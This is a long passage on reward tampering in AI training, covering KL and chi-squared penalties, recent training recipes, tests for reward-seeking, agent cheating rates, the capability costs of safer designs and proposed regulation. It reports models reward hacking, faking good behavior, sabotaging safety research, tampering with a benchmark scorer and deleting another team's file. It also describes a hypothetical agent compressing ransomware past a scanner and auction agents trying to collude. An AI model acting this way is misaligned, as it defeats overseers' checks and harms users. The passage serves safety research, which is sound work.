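Suppose the base policy gets a reward of at least 1,000 once in a million times, purely by error. An agent that makes this happen 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 or more while diverging from the base by 0.08 nats. If the base also gets a reward of at least a million once in a trillion times, the agent can gain as much by making that happen once in 100,000 times, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence as close to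 0 as we like, though that policy may be no more useful than the base.

If the error is light-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls quickly as they get larger, a small divergence allows only a small increase in reward. If the error is also independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, loosening the penalty enough can make the best policy's true utility as high as we like.

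To see which case is more realistic, the researchers examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would score unusually high. An agent that used the best text they found 1% of the time would diverge from the imitator by about 13 nats and raise its average reward by only 0.026. But errors in real reward models probably aren't independent of true quality, so the reassuring theorem may not apply.

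Designers can prevent this failure by capping the reward, and the number from the camera is already capped at 1. A cap doesn't solve the problem of new situations, because that theorem also holds for rewards between 0 and 1.

### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

Small changes in an agent's actions can have large effects over time. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe a program that controls insulin for simulated diabetes patients. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so it learns to make each dose slightly smaller than the base policy would, and the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

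The researchers therefore penalize the difference between the states and actions the agent encounters over time and those the base policy encounters. They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, the agent's average value of π(a)/π₀(a) − 1. In the technician example, the chi-squared divergence would be 1.8 for the extra breaks and about 160,000 for the extra lens-covering, compared with KL divergences of 0.51 and 4.85 nats.

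They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy. Let r be the correlation between measured and true reward under the base policy, G the gain in measured reward, and χ² the chi-squared divergence. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, the gain in true reward is at least

(G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

With r = 0.8, G = 1.5 and χ² = 4, true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the same gain in measured reward required a χ² of 9, the bound would be negative, so it would not guarantee any improvement.

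Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in four simulated tasks. The last is a version of the earlier tomato-watering task, with a sprinkler instead of a bucket to make every tomato look watered. The table shows median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 2.4 |
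| Base policy alone | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.9 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 6.3 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 9.2 |

Penalizing actions prevented the worst results, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks it gave no real improvement over the base policy. These figures use the best penalty strength the researchers found for each method. Designers who can't observe the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

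For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing divergence in states is equivalent to penalizing divergence in actions. The two differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Divergence in states is harder to measure, so the researchers had to train a second network to estimate it. The method still relies on a base policy that rarely reaches bad states, so it doesn't solve the problem of an imitator too uncertain to rule them out.

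### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues' claim that training keeps all the leading language models close to a predictor is no longer accurate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the penalty as typical when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, because the agent might otherwise exploit that model's errors. The reference policy is often a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples, not the original predictor.

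Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and the penalty has become optional in this kind of training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) included it in GRPO, an algorithm that many later recipes adapted. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept it but varied its strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025) dropped it, calling this common practice, and found that this didn't cause over-optimization or make training unstable. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets the penalty to zero.

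The formula in *GLM-5* (2026) for training agents on long tasks has no such penalty either. It leaves out tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them, which limits the size of each update but doesn't pull the model back toward an imitator of people.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead uses KL divergence to train a single model to stay close to more than ten specialist models, which were first trained with reinforcement learning. If a specialist had learned to tamper with its reward, the KL penalty would encourage the final model to do the same. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps the same general sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and imitation of other models. All these recipes are for open models, so they are only indirect evidence about how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train theirs.

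Recent theory gives developers another reason to stop using a fixed base policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty for departing from the original model must be weak for training to improve the model greatly. With such a weak penalty, a standard algorithm can make the best answers extremely rare early in training and then take exponentially long to recover them. The paper recommends a strong penalty for departing from the most recent version of the model, with regular updates to that reference.

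Using each stage's trained policy as the base for the next stage removes most of the protection against reward intervention, because the departures from the original base add up. If training reaches the best policy at each stage, n stages with penalty β have the same result as one stage with penalty β/n for departing from the original base. In the earlier example, a β of 0.1 kept the probability of covering the lens at 20 in a million. After five stages with the same β, it would be about 77%.

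## Whether training produces the agent that the design describes

The calculation for repeated stages of training assumed that each stage reaches the policy that scores highest on its objective. The theorems about boxed, pessimistic and quantilizing agents similarly assume that the agent applies its stated rule every time it acts. But in present systems, training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well, and the finished network then acts without evaluating the objective. A proof about the objective therefore applies to the network only if the network has learned to pursue that objective.

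### How an objective becomes a goal

Training selects behavior, and it can only select behavior that occurs. In policy gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, the training program makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them. Suppose honest work earns 0.7, covering the camera lens earns 1, and the network covers the lens with probability p. The average reward is 0.7 + 0.3p. The pull toward covering the lens, which is the rate at which this average rises with the log-odds of p, is

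0.3 × p × (1 − p)

If the network covers the lens with probability p = 0.5 at each training step, the pull toward covering it is 0.075. If p is one in a million, the pull is 250,000 times weaker, and the network has about a 1% chance of covering the lens at least once in 10,000 steps. So training can end with a network that does its work without covering the lens, even though covering it scores higher under the objective.

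Many different goals can also produce the same behavior in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level and learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. In the camera example, a network might aim at the number on the box, the camera's reading or the completion of its task, and earn the same reward in each case. A trained network may simply have one of these goals and, unlike the agents in Cohen's argument, no uncertainty that would give it a reason to experiment.

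The learned goal can also have a longer horizon than the training objective. Suppose a network trains on ten-step episodes in which honest work yields the most reward over both ten steps and a thousand. A network that plans for reward over the next thousand steps then does as well in training as one that plans for ten. The two behave differently only when a plan is available that takes longer than an episode to increase reward, and training never included such a plan.

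### Does reward training produce a reward-seeker?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that even plain reward training may not produce an agent that mainly seeks reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one.

In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. The robot may later discover what the button does, but its training has strengthened thoughts about trash, not about the button, so it has no obvious reason to seize the button.

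Turner argues that although training selects networks that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot's target is the only red object in the room, training also favors robots that seek red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet it didn't produce people whose main aim is to have as many descendants as possible.

An agent that already has a goal may even avoid tampering. A robot that cares about picking up trash can foresee that pressing its own reward button would teach it to care about the button instead, and the trash would not get picked up. Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, compares this to the many people who refuse an addictive drug that their brain's reward system would favor, because they judge the plan by values they have already learned. Some people with an addiction take medicines such as naltrexone,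 which change the reward system to match those values.

This parallel is less reassuring for AI, because an agent that edits its reward function to suit its existing goal has still taken control of that function. A note in Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope's similar point that the robot would probably want to control the button so that nobody could use it to change its values. The TI-considering agent in the rocks-and-diamonds world protects its reward function for the same reason.

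Turner limits his argument to policy gradient methods and accepts that AIXI, Hutter's idealized reward-maximizing agent, would seize its reward. The agents in the 2022 argument also choose actions by predicted reward. The dispute is therefore about whether training will produce such agents.

The robot example is a poor guide to language models, which are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. Turner has since acknowledged this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously. Critics add that even a simple training algorithm can produce a network that learns and plans internally, and might pursue reward.

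### Agents that must learn new goals

Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that a system is unlikely to become far better than people at getting reward without trying to get it. He accepts that a chess agent might aim to win rather than to get reward. But an agent that can take on new goals as it works has to treat some observation as evidence about what it should do. A chatbot might learn to aim at hearing users say "perfect, that's great", which it could achieve by interfering with its microphone, and the danger is the same whether or not we call those words a reward.

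He thinks the comparison with evolution underestimates future training methods. Evolution is slow and acts only on what has actually happened, and sperm banks are too recent for it to have produced people who take full advantage of them. A training program with a good world-model could train a network on imagined situations, including ones where an old habit no longer brings the most reward. In the lens example, this training could greatly strengthen the very weak tendency to cover the lens.

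Cohen's reply shows that a flexible agent needs evidence about its goal, but not that the agent will mistake the evidence for the goal. The agent, like the assistant that infers whether its user wants tea, has a reason to fake the evidence only if it gives significant weight to a proximal model. Whether a trained network does so depends on what its training made plausible.

### The same doubt about safer designs

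Turner's argument that rewarding a robot for collecting trash needn't produce a reward-seeker also applies to designs meant to avoid reward-seeking. Scoring a network one step at a time needn't make it ignore later steps. A network trained with a pessimistic reward model may learn to write typical-looking answers without considering a worst case. One trained to imitate a technician may predict the technician accurately in pursuit of some other goal, like the treacherous models discussed earlier. Designers can't consistently use this argument to dismiss the risk from reward-seekers while assuming that training will give their own design exactly the goal they intended.

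Cohen's reply offers these designers some hope, because if strong training pushes networks toward whatever maximizes the objective, a network strongly trained on a myopic objective should come closer to being myopic. But the same pressure would make an ordinary reward learner more likely to tamper with its reward.

The horizon of a model's goal also matters when judging present models. According to a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, many people who saw the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model from late in its reinforcement learning at first called the model "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and were less concerned as a result. This description is reassuring only if the model's goal ends with the episode.

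### A test for reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI testing organization Apollo Research, measured how much a model's behavior depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. (A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work.) Their method has three steps:

1. They write thousands of fake articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one behavior and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
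2. They train one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each does what the first set of documents describes as the grader's preference.

The difference between the two rates is the grader gap. It is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the other authority. Without an opposing authority, a model might follow the grader's preference only because it assumed that users wanted the same thing. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the correct authority each time.

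They then tested versions of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the job without that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
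| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The average gap also grew across 14 programming tests that measured harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning in this training run therefore made the model more responsive to its grader in particular.

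This is strong evidence that a model can learn to care about what its grader rewards. But it doesn't show that the model would take control of the grader, because the test didn't measure that. It also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification or to gain influence.

### What models learn from cheating

In 2024, Anthropic studied whether training on milder forms of gaming, such as flattery, could lead a model to tamper with its own reward. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of trials. This shows that the behavior can arise from such training, but it doesn't show that the model had come to prefer reward to its tasks.

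*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes a later experiment in which Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat pervasively. It also faked good behavior, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with hackers, none of which the tasks had rewarded. IBTimes UK reported in *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* that ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but not when it worked as an agent.

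Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable almost eliminated the wider misbehavior. The tasks still rewarded cheating, so the difference must have come from how the model interpreted cheating. This is direct evidence that reward alone doesn't determine what a network learns to pursue.

Cheating and reward-seeking can also occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the grader tests, gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult software tests out of habit, without thinking about reward. A reward-seeker may also behave perfectly if it expects the grader to reward that. Still, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap rose much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned cheating less thoroughly.

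### How often current agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

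Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scorer, but also crossing other boundaries, which may have nothing to do with reward. For example, one agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low cheating rate is also weak evidence that a model doesn't seek reward, because a reward-seeker has no reason to cheat if it expects to lose reward for it.

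In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates between 7.8% and 14.1%, with 475 runs per model. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, so AISI thinks the details of training matter a great deal. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Researchers therefore can't find out a model's goal just by asking it or reading its reasoning.

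Another experiment suggests that agents often cheat because they have seen others cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". An agent that sought reward and believed the label would have had little reason to copy it. Imitation is therefore a better explanation, though some agents may have expected the cheat to pass anyway.

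METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the nearest case to reward intervention, a July 2026 incident in which agents jointly tried to tamper with their benchmark's scorer. The agents may have wanted the score itself, or only to pass the benchmark.

### Which designs depend most on the learned goal

Having the intended goal matters most for a trained short-horizon agent outside a sealed room, because only its lack of interest in later rewards keeps it from making long plans. BoMAI's room would still prevent a network with longer-term goals from acting directly on the outside world during an episode, but the network could use the operator to pursue those goals after the episode. The guarantees for the pessimistic agent and the imitator that asks for help depend on calculations over many hypotheses, so they don't apply to a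 network trained to behave like those agents.

Best-of-N selection depends much less on the learned goal. A program outside the network picks the answer, so the limit on how often it picks a dangerous one holds whatever the network's goal is. A KL penalty applied only during training is weaker, because it constrains the network only in situations that came up in training.

Researchers could adapt the grader test to check a model's horizon. One copy would learn that a small sacrifice now increases reward in later episodes, and the other would learn that it decreases that reward. If the model has a short horizon, both copies should act the same. Researchers could also vary whether the grader's verdict can lead to changes in the model. If a model seeks approval only to avoid modification, it should stop trying to please a grader that can't modify it. To test for reward-seeking in Turner's sense,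 they could offer a model many choices between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task.

A model that recognizes such a test may hide its goal. Højmark and colleagues found a model that sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this. Their results also apply only to the kinds of task they tested. No safe test can give a model a real opportunity to take permanent control of its reward, so researchers have to infer what it would do from smaller choices.

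## What the safer designs cost in capability

Even if developers could train a network to follow one of these designs exactly, it would lose some capability. The table compares eight designs, assuming that the conditions of their theorems hold. The "longest plan" is the length of time over which the agent chooses actions for their results.

| Design | Guaranteed performance | Longest plan | Human attention | Needed in advance | Practical version |
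|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed present reward function | Best possible by that function | Any length | Little, unless people keep correcting the function | A function that can score predicted states | In grid worlds and simulated robots |
| Known utility function | Best possible by that function | Any length | Little | The whole goal, in terms the agent can find in its model | For board games |
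| Boxed agent | The mentor's, eventually | One episode | An operator in every episode, a mentor less and less often | A secure room and a memory penalty | None |
| Short-horizon agent with approval | That of the policy behind the approval | One step or a few | A judgment of each step in training | Step size, horizon and source of approval | Yes |
| Pessimistic agent | The mentor's, eventually | Any length | A mentor, less and less often | A degree of pessimism and a safe mentor | Pessimistic reward models only |
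| Imitation learner | Close to the demonstrator's | None | Demonstrations, and answers if it asks questions | A trustworthy demonstrator | Yes, if it doesn't ask questions |
| Quantilizer | The base distribution's average | A whole policy | Little while it runs | A base distribution, a utility function and q | Best-of-N |
| Reward-seeker held close to an imitator | The imitator's average | The whole task | Little, unless the imitator is pessimistic | A base policy, a reward and a penalty | Yes, with an ordinary imitator |

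Designers who can write down the whole goal can have an agent that plans as far ahead as they like and needs little supervision. In the other six rows, designers can't fully specify good behavior, so they have to use a person or a trusted policy as the standard, and the guarantee is only that the agent will match that standard.

That level is a minimum, and most of these agents can exceed it. *MONA* proves that short-horizon training at least matches an expert if the approval for each action equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after it. For example, if the expert's next action would lead to a total reward of 0.7, but another action would lead to 0.8 if the expert then took over, the agent takes the other action. It can improve on the expert's choice in the same way at every later step, so it never does worse than the expert.

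Nobody can run most of the designs with the strongest theorems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, acknowledges that methods with more general theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time, since very capable AI could plausibly exist by 2030. The plan therefore concentrates on methods that developers can easily add to their existing training.

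The theorems for agents that ask for help limit the number of questions but not the time people need to answer them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, makes a similar point about automation. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. If each one took twice as long, people would save no time.

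### Costs that engineering can and can't remove

Some losses in capability would remain however well engineers built the system, because removing them would also remove the protection. *MONA* gives the example of move 37 in a Go game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players, who recognized only after the game that it was brilliant. If an overseer had thought the move would cut the chance of winning from 50% to 40%, when it actually raised the chance to 60%, an agent trained on the overseer's approval would have played a more ordinary move.

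Developers could teach an agent good moves that its overseer doesn't understand by rewarding the eventual win, but this would also teach the agent any trick that leads to a false win. Go has no such tricks, because its rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, the overseer can't tell whether a plan that nobody understands is a discovery or an exploit.

Other designs meant to avoid this incentive lose capability in similar ways. The pessimistic agent defers to its mentor rather than trying an unprecedented cure. The quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, which also limits how often it takes rare good actions.

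Other capability losses come from how developers implement a design, and developers can reduce these without giving up the protection. In short-horizon training, for example, the safest kind of approval rewards an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally, so the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan. *MONA* generally favors judging an action by how useful it would be if the agent itself continued, which allows plans that the overseer can follow but couldn't have devised. Since developers can collect approval before they deploy the agent, they could even commission a research team to judge a single step. The real outcome would still play no part in the agent's score.

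A short horizon doesn't always reduce performance. For example, an agent might have to choose between a path with successive rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and a path with successive rewards of −1, 10 and −100. If it counts only the next reward, it takes the first path and gets 91 in total. If it counts the next two, it takes the second path, because −1 + 10 is more than 1 − 10, and ends up with −91. *MONA* includes a decision problem with these totals to show that a longer horizon doesn't necessarily bring more reward unless it covers the whole task.

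Shah and colleagues judged that limiting optimization uniformly would reduce performance too much, but that short-horizon training might not. *MONA*, also from Google DeepMind, suggests why. A KL penalty limits distance from the base policy, which has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. The penalty can therefore hold back a better way of proving theorems as much as a new way of deceiving people. Short-horizon training removes only the incentive for plans whose benefit comes later and which the overseer wouldn't have approved. This argument is convincing as long as people can judge individual steps well. If they can't, the overseer's mistakes could reduce performance more than a mild penalty would.

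### What experiments have measured

When researchers compare restricted and unrestricted agents on the same task, the loss in capability they find depends on whether they measure the agent's reward or how well it does the work people wanted. In the grid with the camera, the ordinary agent earned more reward than the short-horizon agent with exact approval but seldom did the intended task. Yu and colleagues tested a penalty for unusual answers and found that it raised accuracy on school mathematics by almost 10 percentage points when there were 512 answers to choose from. In both experiments, the unrestricted system had been exploiting errors in its reward, so the restriction improved the work.

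Other restrictions reduced performance or slowed training. The guardrail that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026 lowered GPT-5.6-Terra's completion score on office tasks by about 5%. Opryshko and colleagues' agents lost no performance, but some took about four times as long to train. Heath's agents with learned approval seldom did the intended task, though longer training might recover much of the lost performance.

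*MONA* also describes an inconclusive experiment in which the restriction made no difference. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a private spending limit, and each had the higher limit in half the auctions. Ordinary agents, which counted rewards over the whole series, could have agreed to let the one with the higher limit win each time for a penny. During training they tried ways to coordinate, such as encoding their limits in their opening bids, but they ended up bidding as high as their limits allowed, just as the short-horizon agents did. The researchers think this was probably due to the training setup, so better-trained ordinary agents might have earned more by colluding.

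Short-horizon training should reduce capability most on tasks that require plans beyond human understanding. None of the tasks tested required such a plan, so the measured losses are probably smaller than they would be on tasks that do.

### The pressure to remove restrictions

Even a small loss of capability may matter to a company with competitors. A common argument is that companies will tend to turn tools, which only advise people, into agents, which act for themselves, because agents earn more. If an assistant proposes 200 actions a day and a person takes two minutes to check each, the checking takes nearly seven hours. If the assistant becomes ten times as fast, the company needs more than eight people to check its proposals. A competitor that lets its system act unchecked avoids this expense, responds to customers sooner, and can train the system on the results of its actions. Christiano's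 objection to BoMAI, that people who rely on a boxed agent's advice would fall behind, is a version of this argument.

Companies compare AI agents with human labor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how coding agents are speeding up AI research, includes a measure of the company's own use of agents relative to the cost of human labor. Shah and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety.

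The counterargument is that much valuable work needs no long-range optimization. A translator, a programmer fixing a bug or a doctor reading a scan can usually learn within hours or days whether the work was good. A longer project often consists of steps that an expert can judge one at a time. Long-range training is also difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has worked well for coding and mathematics, where a program can check answers, but developers find it harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

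The argument about tools and agents is strongest against designs that keep a person involved while the system works, such as the boxed agent and the imitator that stops to ask. It is weaker against short-horizon training, because an agent trained this way can act alone once its training ends. A company would gain from lengthening the horizon only if the agent could learn something from results that its overseers couldn't teach it. That will happen more often as agents surpass the people who judge them, so the pressure to lengthen the horizon will probably grow with capability.

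Companies may also hope to avoid losing capability by training an ordinary agent and penalizing it whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving. *MONA* describes a hypothetical agent trained to make money with a computer, which discovers it can send people ransomware that locks their files until they pay. At first, a scanner detects the malicious code. If developers use the scanner's results in training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The paper compares this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Training gives a short-horizon agent no incentive to learn this trick, because compressing the code wouldn't make the action look more useful to the overseer.

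### Longer tasks and longer horizons

AI systems are quickly becoming able to do longer tasks. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold each year. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models did less well on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful.

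A time horizon in this sense is different from the reward horizon that matters for reward intervention. METR explains that the figure measures how much human labor a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people do. It also varies greatly between kinds of work. Time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, and one 2025 model's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

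The reward horizon depends on which later rewards count when an agent learns or chooses its actions. Developers could train a model for a 27-hour programming job with a horizon of one step by scoring each step separately. A pure imitator could do the same job without counting any rewards. A program that takes a second to recommend a video could count the clicks it will receive over the next year.

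The two kinds of horizon are still related in practice. If developers reward a model only when it finishes a job, longer jobs require a reward horizon of more steps. *MONA* noted in 2025 that developers were already training systems with longer horizons. The longest safe reward horizon may also shrink as models become more capable.

### Restricting long-horizon agents by law

If competition pushes companies toward long-horizon agents, a law could restrict all the companies at once. Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Science* in 2024 that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and require reporting. They want the rules to apply before anyone builds such an agent, because they think tests are unlikely to reveal its tendency to deceive people and resist control.

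The proposal covers planning agents in general, including those that don't learn from rewards, so it would apply to an agent that seeks power to maximize a known utility function. Read literally, it also seems to cover the pessimistic agent, which plans far ahead but whose behavior is provably limited by a theorem. Regulators would have to decide whether such a theorem justifies an exception, and whether it still holds for a practical version of the agent.

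*Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Regulators could observe these actions without knowing what the agent is trying to maximize. But such a rule could burden an imitator that does long jobs alone, while missing an agent that takes few actions and chooses them for their effects years later. Shah and colleagues call for wider agreement on standards and good practice. Companies could adopt these sooner than governments could pass a law, but a company under enough pressure could abandon them.

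A rule based on horizons would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors could find the discount factor and episode length in a company's training records. But the company could lengthen the effective horizon without changing either number, by adding an outer loop that selects agents for their long-run reward.
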